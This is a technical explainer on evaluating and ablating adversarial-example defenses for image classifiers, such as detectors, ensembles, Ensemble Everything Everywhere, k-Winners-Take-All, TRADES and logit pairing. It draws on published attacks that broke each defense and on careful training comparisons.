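Many defenses pre-process an image before it reaches the classifier and then take further steps, such as adding several scores together, rejecting suspicious inputs or taking a vote among networks. A single perturbation then has to meet several conditions at once, and an attack that handles one badly will fail even if the defense is weak. The evaluator therefore looks for the few parts that decide the outcome and attacks those.

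If a defense includes a detector, an attack succeeds on an image only if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector accepts it. Detectors reject some clean images by mistake, and designers usually set the rejection threshold to fix this false-positive rate at a level such as 5%. Variants have to be compared at the same rate, because a detector that rejected every image would stop every attack but leave the classifier unusable.

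### Finding the term that decides the output

Some classifiers add several terms to get a score for each class, then choose the class with the highest score. If $s_t(k)$ is the value of term $t$ for class $k$, the contest between the true class $y$ and a rival $j$ depends only on the differences:

$$\text{score}(y) - \text{score}(j) = \sum_t \big[s_t(y) - s_t(j)\big].$$

Even a large term cancels out if its value is nearly the same for every class, so the evaluator should compare terms by how much they vary between classes, not by their size.

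The generative classifier that Li and colleagues published in 2019 has four such terms. For each class and each randomly drawn hidden vector $\eta$, the score is

$$-(\text{image error}) - (\text{label error}) + \log p(\eta) - \log q(\eta),$$

where $p$ is a fixed standard distribution and $q$ is the distribution that the encoder network produced for that class. The label error is the cross-entropy between the decoded label and the class under test. With invented numbers, the terms for one image might look like this:

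| Term | True class | Rival class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image error | −95.0 | −95.4 | 0.4 |
| Label error | −0.1 | −9.0 | 8.9 |
| $\log p(\eta)$ | −60.2 | −60.0 | −0.2 |
| $-\log q(\eta)$ | 48.1 | 48.3 | −0.2 |
| Total | −107.2 | −116.1 | 8.9 |

The image error is the largest number in the table, but it accounts for only 0.4 points of the lead. An attacker who raised the label error for the true class by 9 would change the answer, even with the other terms unchanged.

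Tramèr and colleagues first tried running PGD for longer and drawing more hidden vectors, but both failed before they made this comparison. They had reason to think the attacks were at fault, because those in the original evaluation had not reduced accuracy to 0% even with a perturbation limit of 0.5 on MNIST. They found that only the label error mattered, because the other three terms varied little from class to class.

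They then used PGD with a single objective, raising the label error for the true class. During the attack they drew 100 hidden vectors per class instead of the usual 10, which is essentially EOT. They tested the resulting adversarial examples on the defense with its original 10 draws, and accuracy was below 5% on both MNIST (at a perturbation limit of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (at 8/255).

A term that varies little on clean images could vary more under attack, so the comparison is worth repeating on adversarial images. The evaluator can also delete the terms that seem unimportant and count how many predictions change.

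### Getting past the classifier and the detector together

The generative classifier's detector compares an image's class probabilities with the average probabilities for training images of the same class. It rejects the image if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is too high. The attack on the label error wasn't designed to avoid this detector, yet the detector caught only 20% of the adversarial images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, so it probably contributed little.

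The remaining images needed a different objective to get past the detector. Minimising the divergence directly was slow, because each step had to compute every class's score, and it didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a clean image from another class and changed the attacked image until the decoder produced similar label scores for both. On CIFAR-10, this got past both the classifier and the detector 99% of the time.

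They then noticed a simpler route. The CIFAR-10 version doesn't work on pixels. An ordinary pre-trained network called VGG first converts the image into features $\Phi(x)$, and the rest of the defense uses only those. The attacker can therefore minimise

$$L(x') = \lVert \Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $x_t$ is a clean image from another class. If the distance reached zero, every later part would receive exactly the input that it receives for $x_t$. The four terms, the sampling and the detector would then treat the attacked image as a clean image of the wrong class. This attack succeeded every time.

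The most important part of the CIFAR-10 defense was therefore an undefended network that its designers had added to make the method work on larger images. Before running any attack, an evaluator can find a bottleneck like this by tracing each component's inputs.

The MNIST version has no such network, and the earlier fixed-seed test showed that its remaining resistance came from random sampling. In that test, Tramèr and colleagues raised the label error until the detector also accepted the image.

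### Detectors with opposing requirements

A detector's score can also be split into terms. Roth and colleagues proposed a detector in 2019 that adds random noise $\delta$ to an image and measures how far the classifier's margin falls. The margin $m$ is the gap between the raw score of the predicted class and that of another class, and the detector rejects the image if

$$m(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m(x+\delta)\big]$$

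is above a threshold. For example, a clean image might have a margin of 9 without noise and 8 with it, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the margin as high as it can, so its image might go from 30 to 12, a drop of 18. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, so its image might go from 0.5 to −4, a drop of 4.5. A threshold of 3 would catch both attacks.

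Roth and colleagues also tested PGD with EOT, which makes the prediction more stable under noise but still leaves the margin without noise abnormally high. They claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimized adversarial images to match the raw scores of a clean image from another class, which makes the margin without noise look normal. The detector caught 17% of these adversarial images. When they also averaged the matching objective over the noise, it caught none, a rate lower than its false positive rate on clean images.

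A version of the detector that used ten sources of noise caught only 10% in the first of those attacks. Each extra test gives a clean image another chance to fail, so the designers had to loosen the thresholds to keep the false-positive rate fixed, and the extra tests didn't make up for that.

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (2019) proposes a detector that tests each image against two opposing conditions. The model's probabilities must barely change when noise is added, which favours images far from the decision boundary. PGD must also turn the image into an adversarial example within a set number of steps, which favours images close to the boundary. Attackers had already beaten a similar noise test used alone, but the step limit would have stopped their attack.

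An ablation with standard attacks would probably make this pair of tests look excellent. High-confidence examples would get through if the step count were removed, and barely adversarial ones would get through if the noise test were removed, but neither kind would pass both tests. Each test would therefore have a large leave-one-out contribution, and the interaction would be strongly positive. But if a single image could pass both tests, these results would come almost entirely from the attacks' failure to find it.

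The designers had looked for such images with a loss made of four terms. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that PGD could optimise all four at once and expected the ordinary classification loss to dominate. Their own attack doesn't combine any losses:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$.
2. Blend it with the original as $x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$. Every blend stays within the perturbation limit.
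3. If the blend passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary, move it closer. If it is too close, move it away. Repeat as a binary search until it passes both tests.
4. If a blend fails both tests, start again with a new $x'$.

They had first tried 1,000 values of $\alpha$ for each image, which took several minutes because the detector runs PGD on every check. This first search also sometimes missed solutions with $\alpha$ below 0.0001. The binary search reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

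### Comparing a combination with its strongest part

A combined defense should be clearly harder to beat than its best part alone. The difference is

$$\text{gain} = R(F) - \max_i R(\{i\}),$$

and an evaluator who has run the add-one-in variants already has the measurements needed to estimate it. A large improvement over the undefended model says little about the gain, since one part may supply all of it.

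He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. Their attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so they report distances instead of accuracies. The distance is the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing 100 pixel values by 0.138 each gives a distance of 1.38. A larger average distance indicates a stronger defense, but each measured distance is an upper bound on the smallest one that would work.

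One of the defenses they tested was feature squeezing, which runs the same classifier on three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colour levels, and one passed through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The defense rejects the image if any two of the three sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Its designers expected colour reduction and median filtering to complement each other, because the first removes small changes to many pixels and the second removes large changes to a few.

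He and colleagues attacked each filter alone, then the complete detector. They succeeded on every image in all of these tests, with these average distances:

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter alone (2×2) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, colour reduction accounted for most of the improvement, and attacking the combination took only 23% more distortion. The median filter added very little, and a larger 5×5 filter made the classifier easier to attack, at a distortion of 0.612. SABRE's protection on MNIST also came from rounding pixels to black or white.

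He et al. describe a distance of 4.76 as still very small, which seems generous because it is equivalent to switching about 23 pixels from black to white, and switching 25 can change which digit people read. The combination made MNIST attacks noticeably harder, but it was only modestly better than its strongest part.

### How a combination can appear weaker than one of its parts

The CIFAR-10 column shows the combined detector failing at a smaller distance than colour reduction alone. This could happen for three different reasons.

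The attack on colour reduction alone may have been weaker. Rounding has no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran their search on the classifier without rounding and checked at each step whether the rounded copy happened to be misclassified. For the combined detector, they also used the gradient through the median filter, which may have led the search to changes that survived rounding. Here they were looking for images that get the same wrong label in every version. Any such image also fools the colour-reduced classifier, so its distance is an upper bound on the distance needed to beat colour reduction. If the images in the two tests are comparable, the average of 0.945 for colour reduction alone is at least 0.34 too high.

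The choice of attack made a big difference on MNIST as well. Another method that He et al. tried, which searched directly over rounded images, needed an average distance of 7.49 to beat 1-bit colour reduction, compared with 3.86 for the simpler search. If they had used only that method against colour reduction, the combination would have looked weaker on MNIST too.

A combination may also use a part differently. When colour reduction is used alone, the model classifies the rounded image. Feature squeezing instead compares the model's probabilities for the rounded image with those for the other versions, and rejects the input if they differ too much. Suppose the original image gets 0.55 for the wrong class and 0.45 for the right one, while the rounded copy gets 0.45 and 0.55. The model classifies the rounded copy correctly, but the probabilities differ by only 0.2 in total. He and colleagues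 used a threshold of 0.3076, so the detector would accept the image and its wrong label.

Finally, combining the parts may have forced the designers to loosen their thresholds, as in the detector with ten sources of noise, and looser thresholds do reduce robustness.

Testing the combined attack's images on each part separately helps distinguish these cases. If the images also defeat a part on its own, the earlier attack on that part was too weak, and its measured robustness was too high. If the part still classifies or rejects them correctly, the combined defense has lost some of that part's protection.

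### Joined detectors and voting networks

He and colleagues also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong and colleagues had trained a classifier to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues had trained a similar one on the network's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues had estimated how typical an image's activations were in the last hidden layer. The combination rejected an image if any of the three detectors did.

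To attack all three at once, He and colleagues treated "adversarial" as an extra class. Let $D(x)$ be the highest of the three detector scores, which is positive if any detector rejects the image, and let $F(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw score for class $i$. They gave the extra class the score

$$\big(D(x) + 1\big)\cdot \max_i F(x)_i.$$

When $D(x)$ and the highest ordinary score are both positive, the extra class beats every ordinary class. An attack that makes a wrong ordinary class win must therefore have passed all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, such attacks needed an average distance of 0.18, compared with 0.11 against the undefended network. He et al. report that attacks on the strongest single detector needed nearly as much.

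They suspected that images made to fool one detector would often fool the others too, so they measured it:

| Images made to fool | Also fooled Gong | Also fooled Metzen | Also fooled Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

The last column shows that Feinman's detector adds almost nothing against an attacker who has beaten either of the others. The other two look less redundant, with transfer rates of 18% and 21%. Low transfer between parts is weak evidence that they are hard to beat together, though, because these images were made to fool only one detector. The joint attack fooled all three with a small increase in distortion.

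The third defense they tested was an ensemble of specialists for MNIST. It has one network that recognises all ten digits and 20 that each recognise only some of them, chosen according to which digits attacks tend to confuse. The designers expected that no attack could fool every relevant network at once. He and colleagues added up the losses of all the networks that could recognise the attack's target digit, and their attack made those networks agree on the wrong answer for every image.

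The average distance was 2.50, which the paper reports as 81.2% more than for a single network. That implies a baseline of 1.38, the same as in the feature-squeezing test. Any wrong answer seems to have counted as success in the baseline attack, while the attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen one, which is harder. If so, some of the 81% increase comes from the change of goal. For the 33 images whose target was a digit commonly confused with the original, the average was only 1.86. A fair comparison would use the same goal for both attacks.

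EMPIR, a 2020 defense, takes a majority vote among three networks. One uses ordinary numerical precision, and the other two round their weights and internal values to 2 or 4 bits. Its designers hoped that no attack would work on all three. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken two other ensembles, one built on error-correcting codes and one trained with a loss that encouraged disagreement. They first attacked EMPIR with the simplest objective they could think of, averaging the three networks' probabilities and running 100 steps of PGD on the result.

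This objective doesn't quite match the vote, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the networks and may waste effort on the third. Accuracy still fell to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031, whereas the designers had reported 13.5% at a limit more than three times as large. Tramèr and colleagues didn't attack the networks one at a time, so we can't tell from this test which was strongest. But the ensemble's accuracy was only 1.5%, so it can't have beaten its strongest member by more than 1.5 points at that limit.

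### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A more recent defense combines several of these ideas. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, give the classifier four copies of each image at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. They also train a simple classifier on each of the network's intermediate layers and combine the predictions into what they call a self-ensemble.

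They based the self-ensemble on an experiment with ResNet152, a large network. They attacked one layer's classifier at a time and measured the accuracy of the others. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero, but attacks on early layers left the middle and late layers mostly unaffected. Attacks on the middle and late layers also had mostly local effects.

They combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which has three steps:

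1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all its scores, so no predictor can dominate by using large numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median of the predictors' scores, or a fixed rank such as the third highest.

An ordinary average lets an attacker win by making one predictor extremely confident, and CrossMax is meant to prevent that. Without adversarial training, the complete defense scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under the version of AutoAttack for random models. The paper gives these CIFAR-10 results for successive versions:

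| Version | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy listed for AutoAttack's last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| Self-ensemble | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 71.88% | 68.75% |

The two columns probably differ because the first gives accuracy when the finished images go through the random model again. Combining the layers adds about 12 points in the first column and 22 in the second, so the choice of column matters for the ablation. Each result comes from only 128 images, so the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points.

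Fort and Lakshminarayanan ablated CrossMax on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was 57.81% with the complete rule, 39.06% when an average replaced the last step, and 40.62% when they also removed both subtractions. It was 1.56% when they kept the original last step but only the second subtraction. They reasoned that if CrossMax were masking gradients, accuracy should have collapsed when they replaced the last step with an average. It didn't, so they concluded that accidental masking was very unlikely.

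The ablation can't support that conclusion, because every variant kept the random noise, the shifts and the stack of resolutions. If those parts made the attack fail, they would have kept accuracy high in all the variants. The plain average also kept 40.62% accuracy, so most of the measured robustness, real or not, must have come from something other than CrossMax.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attributed the high scores to gradient masking by both the randomness and the method of combining predictions. They replaced CrossMax with a mean to make the defense easier to attack, then tried the resulting images on the full defense. In the corrected version of their paper, successive improvements to the attack lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.8% on CIFAR-100. The defense kept little of its claimed robustness, even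 though attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, which had also made it seem convincing.

The first version of their paper had reported accuracy near zero, but the attack contained an error. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the perturbation limit from the start of each round instead of from the original image. The total change was 8/255 after one round and about 15.8/255 after two, and could reach 160/255 after all 20. The researchers acknowledged the mistake when Fort pointed it out. An evaluator can catch such an error by comparing every finished image with the original before counting it as a success. Without that check, an ablation could show every variant at zero and suggest that no component adds robustness.

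Fort also measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combined all 54 layers of the network. This doesn't conflict with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who tested a demonstration version. Both results are upper bounds and far below the original 48%. Some robustness may remain, but nobody has shown how much of it each component provides.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count against the model, because the perturbation changes what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. Two images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often attacks change what people see.

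### When layers fail independently

The usual argument for layering is that an attack has to beat every layer. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of attacks get past all three. This calculation is sound for an attacker who makes images without knowing about the detectors. Feature squeezing reached 99.74% detection accuracy in its designers' tests against such attackers.

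An adaptive attacker doesn't submit random attacks and hope. Let $E_i$ be the set of allowed images that fool layer $i$. The combination fails if

$$E_1 \cap E_2 \cap \dots \cap E_n \neq \varnothing,$$

so even one image in all of the sets is enough. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, and at the 8/255 limit each can take up to 17 levels, which gives as many as $10^{3780}$ allowed images. Suppose one in a million fools each of three layers, independently. About $10^{3762}$ images would still fool all three. They would be extremely rare, but attacks based on gradients are good at finding rare images.

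Layers can stop an adaptive attacker only if their requirements conflict, so that another layer detects any input that fools the first. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" made a sensible attempt at this with two tests, but adversarial examples could still pass both. Layers can also make the search for an attack harder, for example if the attacker can't observe one of them, but that protection depends on the threat model and disappears in a white-box test.

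Ensemble designers often try to make their networks disagree so that fewer adversarial examples transfer between them. *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity*, a 2025 paper, finds that the robustness of the individual networks can make this harder. Limiting how sharply a network's output changes with its input makes a single network more robust but helps an ensemble less. An evaluator therefore can't predict an ensemble's robustness from its members' scores alone.

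Measured disagreement also depends on the attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows example images attacked against an ensemble that randomly chooses between two ImageNet classifiers. At the same limit of 4/255, the images from APGD, an improved version of PGD, fooled neither classifier, while those from ARC, an attack designed for these ensembles, fooled both. The same caution applies to the layer experiment by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who attacked each layer separately. To test whether layers fail independently, an evaluator has to attack them together.

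Some combinations keep part of their robustness in such a test. A 2020 defense by Yin and colleagues trains one detector for each class on adversarial examples. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a class and that class's detector decides whether to accept the image. Yin and colleagues tested this version by trying to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only one of them could reject the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the classifier and the relevant detector for one target class at a time, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a 5% false-positive rate. The classifier was undefended, so the remaining robustness probably came from the detectors.

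A second version of the defense drops the ordinary classifier and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, and doubling the attack steps and using ten random starts lowered it by only about one more point. The detectors therefore seem to provide real protection, but less than ordinary adversarial training of a single network.

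## Testing parts that act during training

An evaluator can delete a filter or a detector from a finished model, but not an extra term in the training loss, because that term affects the model only through its weights.

### Why each variant needs its own training run

Suppose a designer trains a network by minimising its usual loss $L$ plus a penalty $P$ with strength $\lambda$:

$$\theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[L(\theta) + \lambda P(\theta)\big].$$

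Setting $\lambda$ to zero after training changes nothing, because the program that classifies images never computes $P$. The evaluator has to train a second network with $\lambda = 0$ and compare its robust accuracy with that of the original network.

An activation function is the simple non-linear operation that a network applies to each layer's output. The fair way to test an unusual one is again to retrain the network with a standard function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The evaluator could swap in ReLU without retraining, because the activation function is still there when the model runs. But training fitted the weights to the original function, so the swap would probably ruin accuracy on clean images too.

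Designers often combine a new training part with adversarial training. The baseline is then adversarial training alone, because a comparison with an undefended network would measure the combined effect of both rather than the effect of the new part.

This is practical for small models. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) adversarially trained a ResNet-18, a common small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in just under two hours. Training the baseline and the combination three times each would take about 12 hours.

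### When the training attack is too weak

Adversarial training needs the worst perturbation of each image but has to settle for whatever its attack finds. If $a_\theta(x)$ is the perturbation that the attack returns, then

$$L(\theta, x + a_\theta(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images its attack produces, either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail. A component that obstructs gradients makes the attack fail from the start, so the network trains on nearly harmless images and learns little from them. Combining such a component with adversarial training can then produce a less robust network than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding and the adversarially trained version of ME-Net.

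The most extreme case is k-Winners-Take-All (Xiao et al., 2020), which replaces ReLU with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in a layer's output and sets the rest to zero. In the strongest version, $k$ was a tenth of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the network's output can change abruptly. Xiao and colleagues intended this, because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, they claimed 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

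The attacks in the original evaluation ran for only 20 to 40 steps and never restarted. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps of PGD, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the network's scores very close to a clean image and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient gives the slope only within one flat stretch, so it doesn't indicate how the scores change past the next jump.

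The attack estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Pan and Yao measured 44.33% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone. The training recipes differ, but ordinary differences would not explain a 44-point gap, so k-Winners-Take-All must have destroyed almost all the benefit of adversarial training. With the claimed figure of 50.0%, k-Winners-Take-All would have appeared to add nearly 6 points.

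This doesn't prove that the activation function itself rules out robustness. Training against the stronger attack would test that, but it would take far too much computation because each attack step uses 20,000 perturbations.

### Losses that change how the network is trained

A new loss may lead to an inflated claim even if it leaves the gradients usable. In 2019, Pang and colleagues trained an ensemble with two extra terms in its loss. One rewarded uncertainty in the combined prediction, and the other rewarded differences between the networks' predictions for the wrong classes, so that one perturbation would be less likely to fool them all. Pang and colleagues claimed 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.01, less than a third of the usual limit.

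Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in these terms that should mask gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work. They suspected that the original attacks had stopped too soon. Those attacks took 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel could change by the full limit only if every step went in the same direction. A pixel that started at a random point on one side of the allowed range could not reach the opposite end. This probably explains the odd original result that an attack starting from the clean image did better than PGD, which differs only in starting from a random point.

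They improved the attack one change at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Added a different attack | 5% |
| Repeated that attack on the surviving images | 0% |

The different attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The designers had also used several attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD and failed together.

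Retraining was unnecessary because the full defense already had 0% robust accuracy. Removing the diversity loss cannot lower this accuracy, so the loss's leave-one-out contribution at this limit is zero or negative.

Sometimes the attacker has to change the attack's loss to suit the one used in training. The defense that assigns each image to the nearest of several fixed points produced extreme scores, near 0 for the chosen class and near −200 for the others. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. When Tramèr and colleagues directly minimised the distance to each wrong class's point, accuracy fell below 0.5%. An ablation that relied on the cross-entropy attack would have overstated how much the new training loss contributes to robustness.

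### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. It penalises a network for giving different raw scores, or logits, to a clean image and an adversarial version of it. They claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class at a limit of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for standard adversarial training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the released model's accuracy to 0.6%. Running the designers' own attack for 100 steps instead of 20 had already lowered accuracy significantly. The designers accepted the result but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released.

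Engstrom and his co-authors also found two changes from standard adversarial training besides the penalty. The main loss used clean images, and the training attack aimed for a chosen wrong class instead of any error, which made the attack weaker. Comparing the two methods therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes.

To separate the effects, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with and without each part. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 16/255, with "half" meaning that half the training images were adversarial:

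| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing without adversarial training | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half adversarial | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial, with pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Fully adversarial | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully adversarial, with pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Under the short attack, pairing adds about 3 points to both kinds of adversarial training. Under the long attack, it still adds 3.2 points to the half version but nothing to the full one. The pattern is the same on Tiny ImageNet, where pairing adds 4.1 points to the half version and 0.2 to the full one. Pairing seems to make up for adversarial training that the network didn't get. That is plausible, because the penalty itself needs adversarial images, so even the row of the table labeled as having no adversarial training includes some through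 the penalty.

The evidence for even this gain is modest. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images, so a difference of 3.2 points is only just outside the margin of error, and that margin doesn't account for variation between training runs. They conclude that pairing may provide some robustness, but much less than its designers claimed.

They also tested logit squeezing, a method from the same designers that needs less computation, penalises large scores and uses no adversarial images. Its accuracy on MNIST was 70.6% under PGD's default settings but 5.0% under larger steps with 10,000 restarts. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that pairing also works partly by limiting the scores, and raises the question of whether the two effects can be separated. An evaluator could try to separate them by combining adversarial training with a penalty on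 score size alone, then comparing that variant with the paired one.

### Training settings as hidden components

Flawed attacks explain most of the cases so far. But even when the attack is sound, a new loss can look better than it is if the baseline was trained with worse settings.

The training method TRADES replaces the loss of standard adversarial training with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

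where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's probabilities move when the image changes. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and stability, and *SORA* (2026) gives its designers' recommended value for CIFAR-10 as 6. Researchers generally regarded TRADES as a substantial improvement over standard adversarial training.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found another explanation. In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, for as long as training lasts. In adversarial training, robust accuracy peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. The designers of TRADES had stopped training near the peak, while the usual baseline had trained to the end. Rice and colleagues measured both methods at both points:

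| Method | Most robust point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

TRADES at its peak scores 7.3 points higher than the baseline at the end of training. When both are compared at the same stage, the difference is −0.9 or +0.8 points, depending on the stage. Stopping early adds 6.5 to 8.2 points, so it accounts for most or all of the 7.3-point gain.

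Choosing the stopping point by test-set accuracy can inflate the result, but it had little effect here. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point with 1,000 images held out of training and lost only 0.2 points. They also tried five other remedies for overfitting, and none of them alone beat early stopping. Combining a remedy with early stopping clearly helped only when they added 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%.

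The amount of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, can matter almost as much. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings in 21 papers on adversarial training. The number of passes through the training data ranged from 30 to 300, and the papers used three different values of weight decay. With a larger network, they measured these accuracies under AutoAttack:

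| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

TRADES gains 2.2 or 1.6 points when the settings match. When they differ, its apparent effect ranges from −1.3 to +5.1 points. The mismatch does not show up in clean accuracy, which for standard adversarial training was 86.14% at the smaller value and 86.07% at the larger.

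Rice and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for TRADES, while Pang and colleagues found a small one. The choice of attack may partly explain the difference. Rice and colleagues used PGD, and at the larger weight decay, the advantage was 0.8 points under 10-step PGD and 1.6 under AutoAttack.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The variants should have the same architecture, training data and rule for when to stop training. Any technique that isn't under test should be in all of them or none. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) studied a complex method that pushes training images away from the decision boundary. The original method also averaged the network's weights over training and used 10 million synthetic images. They left both out of every variant, then built up from an older, simpler method by adding the complex method's remaining parts in turn.

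It is fairer to try the same number of settings for every variant, and choose among them on held-out images, than to give every variant identical settings. When Pang and colleagues tried different activation functions, several performed much worse with the usual weight decay, so the team used a tenth of it for those. Using one value throughout would have penalised these functions for an unsuitable setting.

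An evaluator can check the training attack by running it and a much stronger attack on the finished model. If adding a component makes the gap between their success rates far wider than it is with adversarial training alone, the network probably trained on weak adversarial examples.

Each variant also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because some methods are unstable. Fast methods use a single gradient step to make each training example, which saves time but can make the model suddenly lose almost all robustness while clean accuracy stays high. Pan and Yao trained every method three times. The standard deviation was 0.08 points for standard adversarial training but 25.27 for a fast method called ELLE, which averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce ELLE's figures, in which case a single run could have given either result.

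For small differences, three runs are barely enough. If two variants have standard deviations of $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}.$$

With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.18 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 points. Allowing for the small number of runs, the 95% interval is about ±0.4 points.

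### Which training parts still help

Pan and Yao provide one of the most useful recent tests because they reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase, with the same network, schedule and data. Most of the methods are fast alternatives to standard adversarial training, with special ways of starting the attack or extra penalties to prevent collapse. Some of the CIFAR-10 results were:

| Method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
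|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.31% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| The same with weight averaging | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT (fast) | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET (fast) | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average as the final model. It seems to add 6.2 points with almost no extra computation. Some of that gain may come from label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, if the plain version also lacked label smoothing. Pan and Yao used both techniques with the fast methods.

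LIET appears to gain 5.7 points over the plain baseline under AutoAttack, but it scores 0.5 points below the averaged baseline. Its special training steps therefore save more than half the training time but add no robustness. The 50-step PGD results alone would not have shown this, because LIET beats the averaged baseline by 1.8 points on that attack.

PGD also overstates the robustness of other fast methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy for its own method under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

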